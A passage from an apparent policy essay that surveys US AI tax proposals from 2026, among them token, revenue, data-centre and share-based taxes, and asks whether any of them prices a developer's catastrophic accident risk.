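By the end of 2026, American politicians had proposed many taxes on AI, mostly in response to job losses, data centres and the concentration of wealth. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans to spread the gains from the AI boom by taxing tokens or the energy that data centres use.

The proposal closest to an output tax is a House bill that Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced in August. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The revenue tax would also cover some transactions between related companies, so it might apply to part of a developer's internal use. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

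| Proposal | What it would tax | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Tokens or AI revenue | Creating jobs if AI causes unemployment |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares | Giving the public a share of AI companies |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Digital advertising, use of data and AI companies' excess profits | Supporting workers, infrastructure and the environment |
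| Senator Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly according to their data centres' energy use | Investing in workers |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Data centres | Covering local costs and helping displaced workers |
| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of the price of tokens | Protecting public revenue and living standards |

None of these taxes would vary with the risk of an accident, so a developer that became more careless would pay the same amount. At $68 billion in revenue, the hypothetical developer would pay about $2 billion a year under the 3% rate in the House bill. That happens to equal its unpaid expected harm if the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.02%, but its tax would go up if unemployment rose, even if that chance stayed the same.

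Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026) reports that the Sanders proposal would apply to companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue and give the public a direct say in how they develop the technology. A government that owned half of a developer could insist on more precautions, but it would also profit if the developer released its models sooner.

Support for token taxes extends beyond Congress. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10% token tax. At the hypothetical developer's average price of $6.80 per million tokens, that tax would be $0.68, not far below the $0.98 that would cover its unpaid risk. The similarity is a coincidence, and a developer would still pay the same rate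 for safe and dangerous models.

Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress by approving what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax could encourage companies to use less electricity, but that wouldn't necessarily make their models less dangerous.

Many states have been doing the reverse by giving data centres tax breaks. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in 2026 but lost $1.6 billion, and the governor then paused new applications. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. Like a small tax on computing, ending these exemptions would make computing more expensive for AI developers without rewarding them for taking care.

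Ramzanali catalogues 34 taxes, including taxes on tokens, AI revenue, chips and data centres. The aims he lists for them include raising revenue, making data centres pay for their effects on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting the power of large companies, but not reducing accident risk. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the harms an AI tax might address, but they call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative and do not propose a rate. Trout's fee for government indemnity, which a developer would pay for each training run, is still closer to a price on accident risk than any of the taxes before Congress.

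An AI tax could still improve safety if the government spent the revenue on oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for 2026. A tax of one cent per million tokens on the hypothetical developer alone would raise ten times as much. The revenue could pay for inspectors to check developers' precautions and test models before release. The government could also set such a small tax without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.
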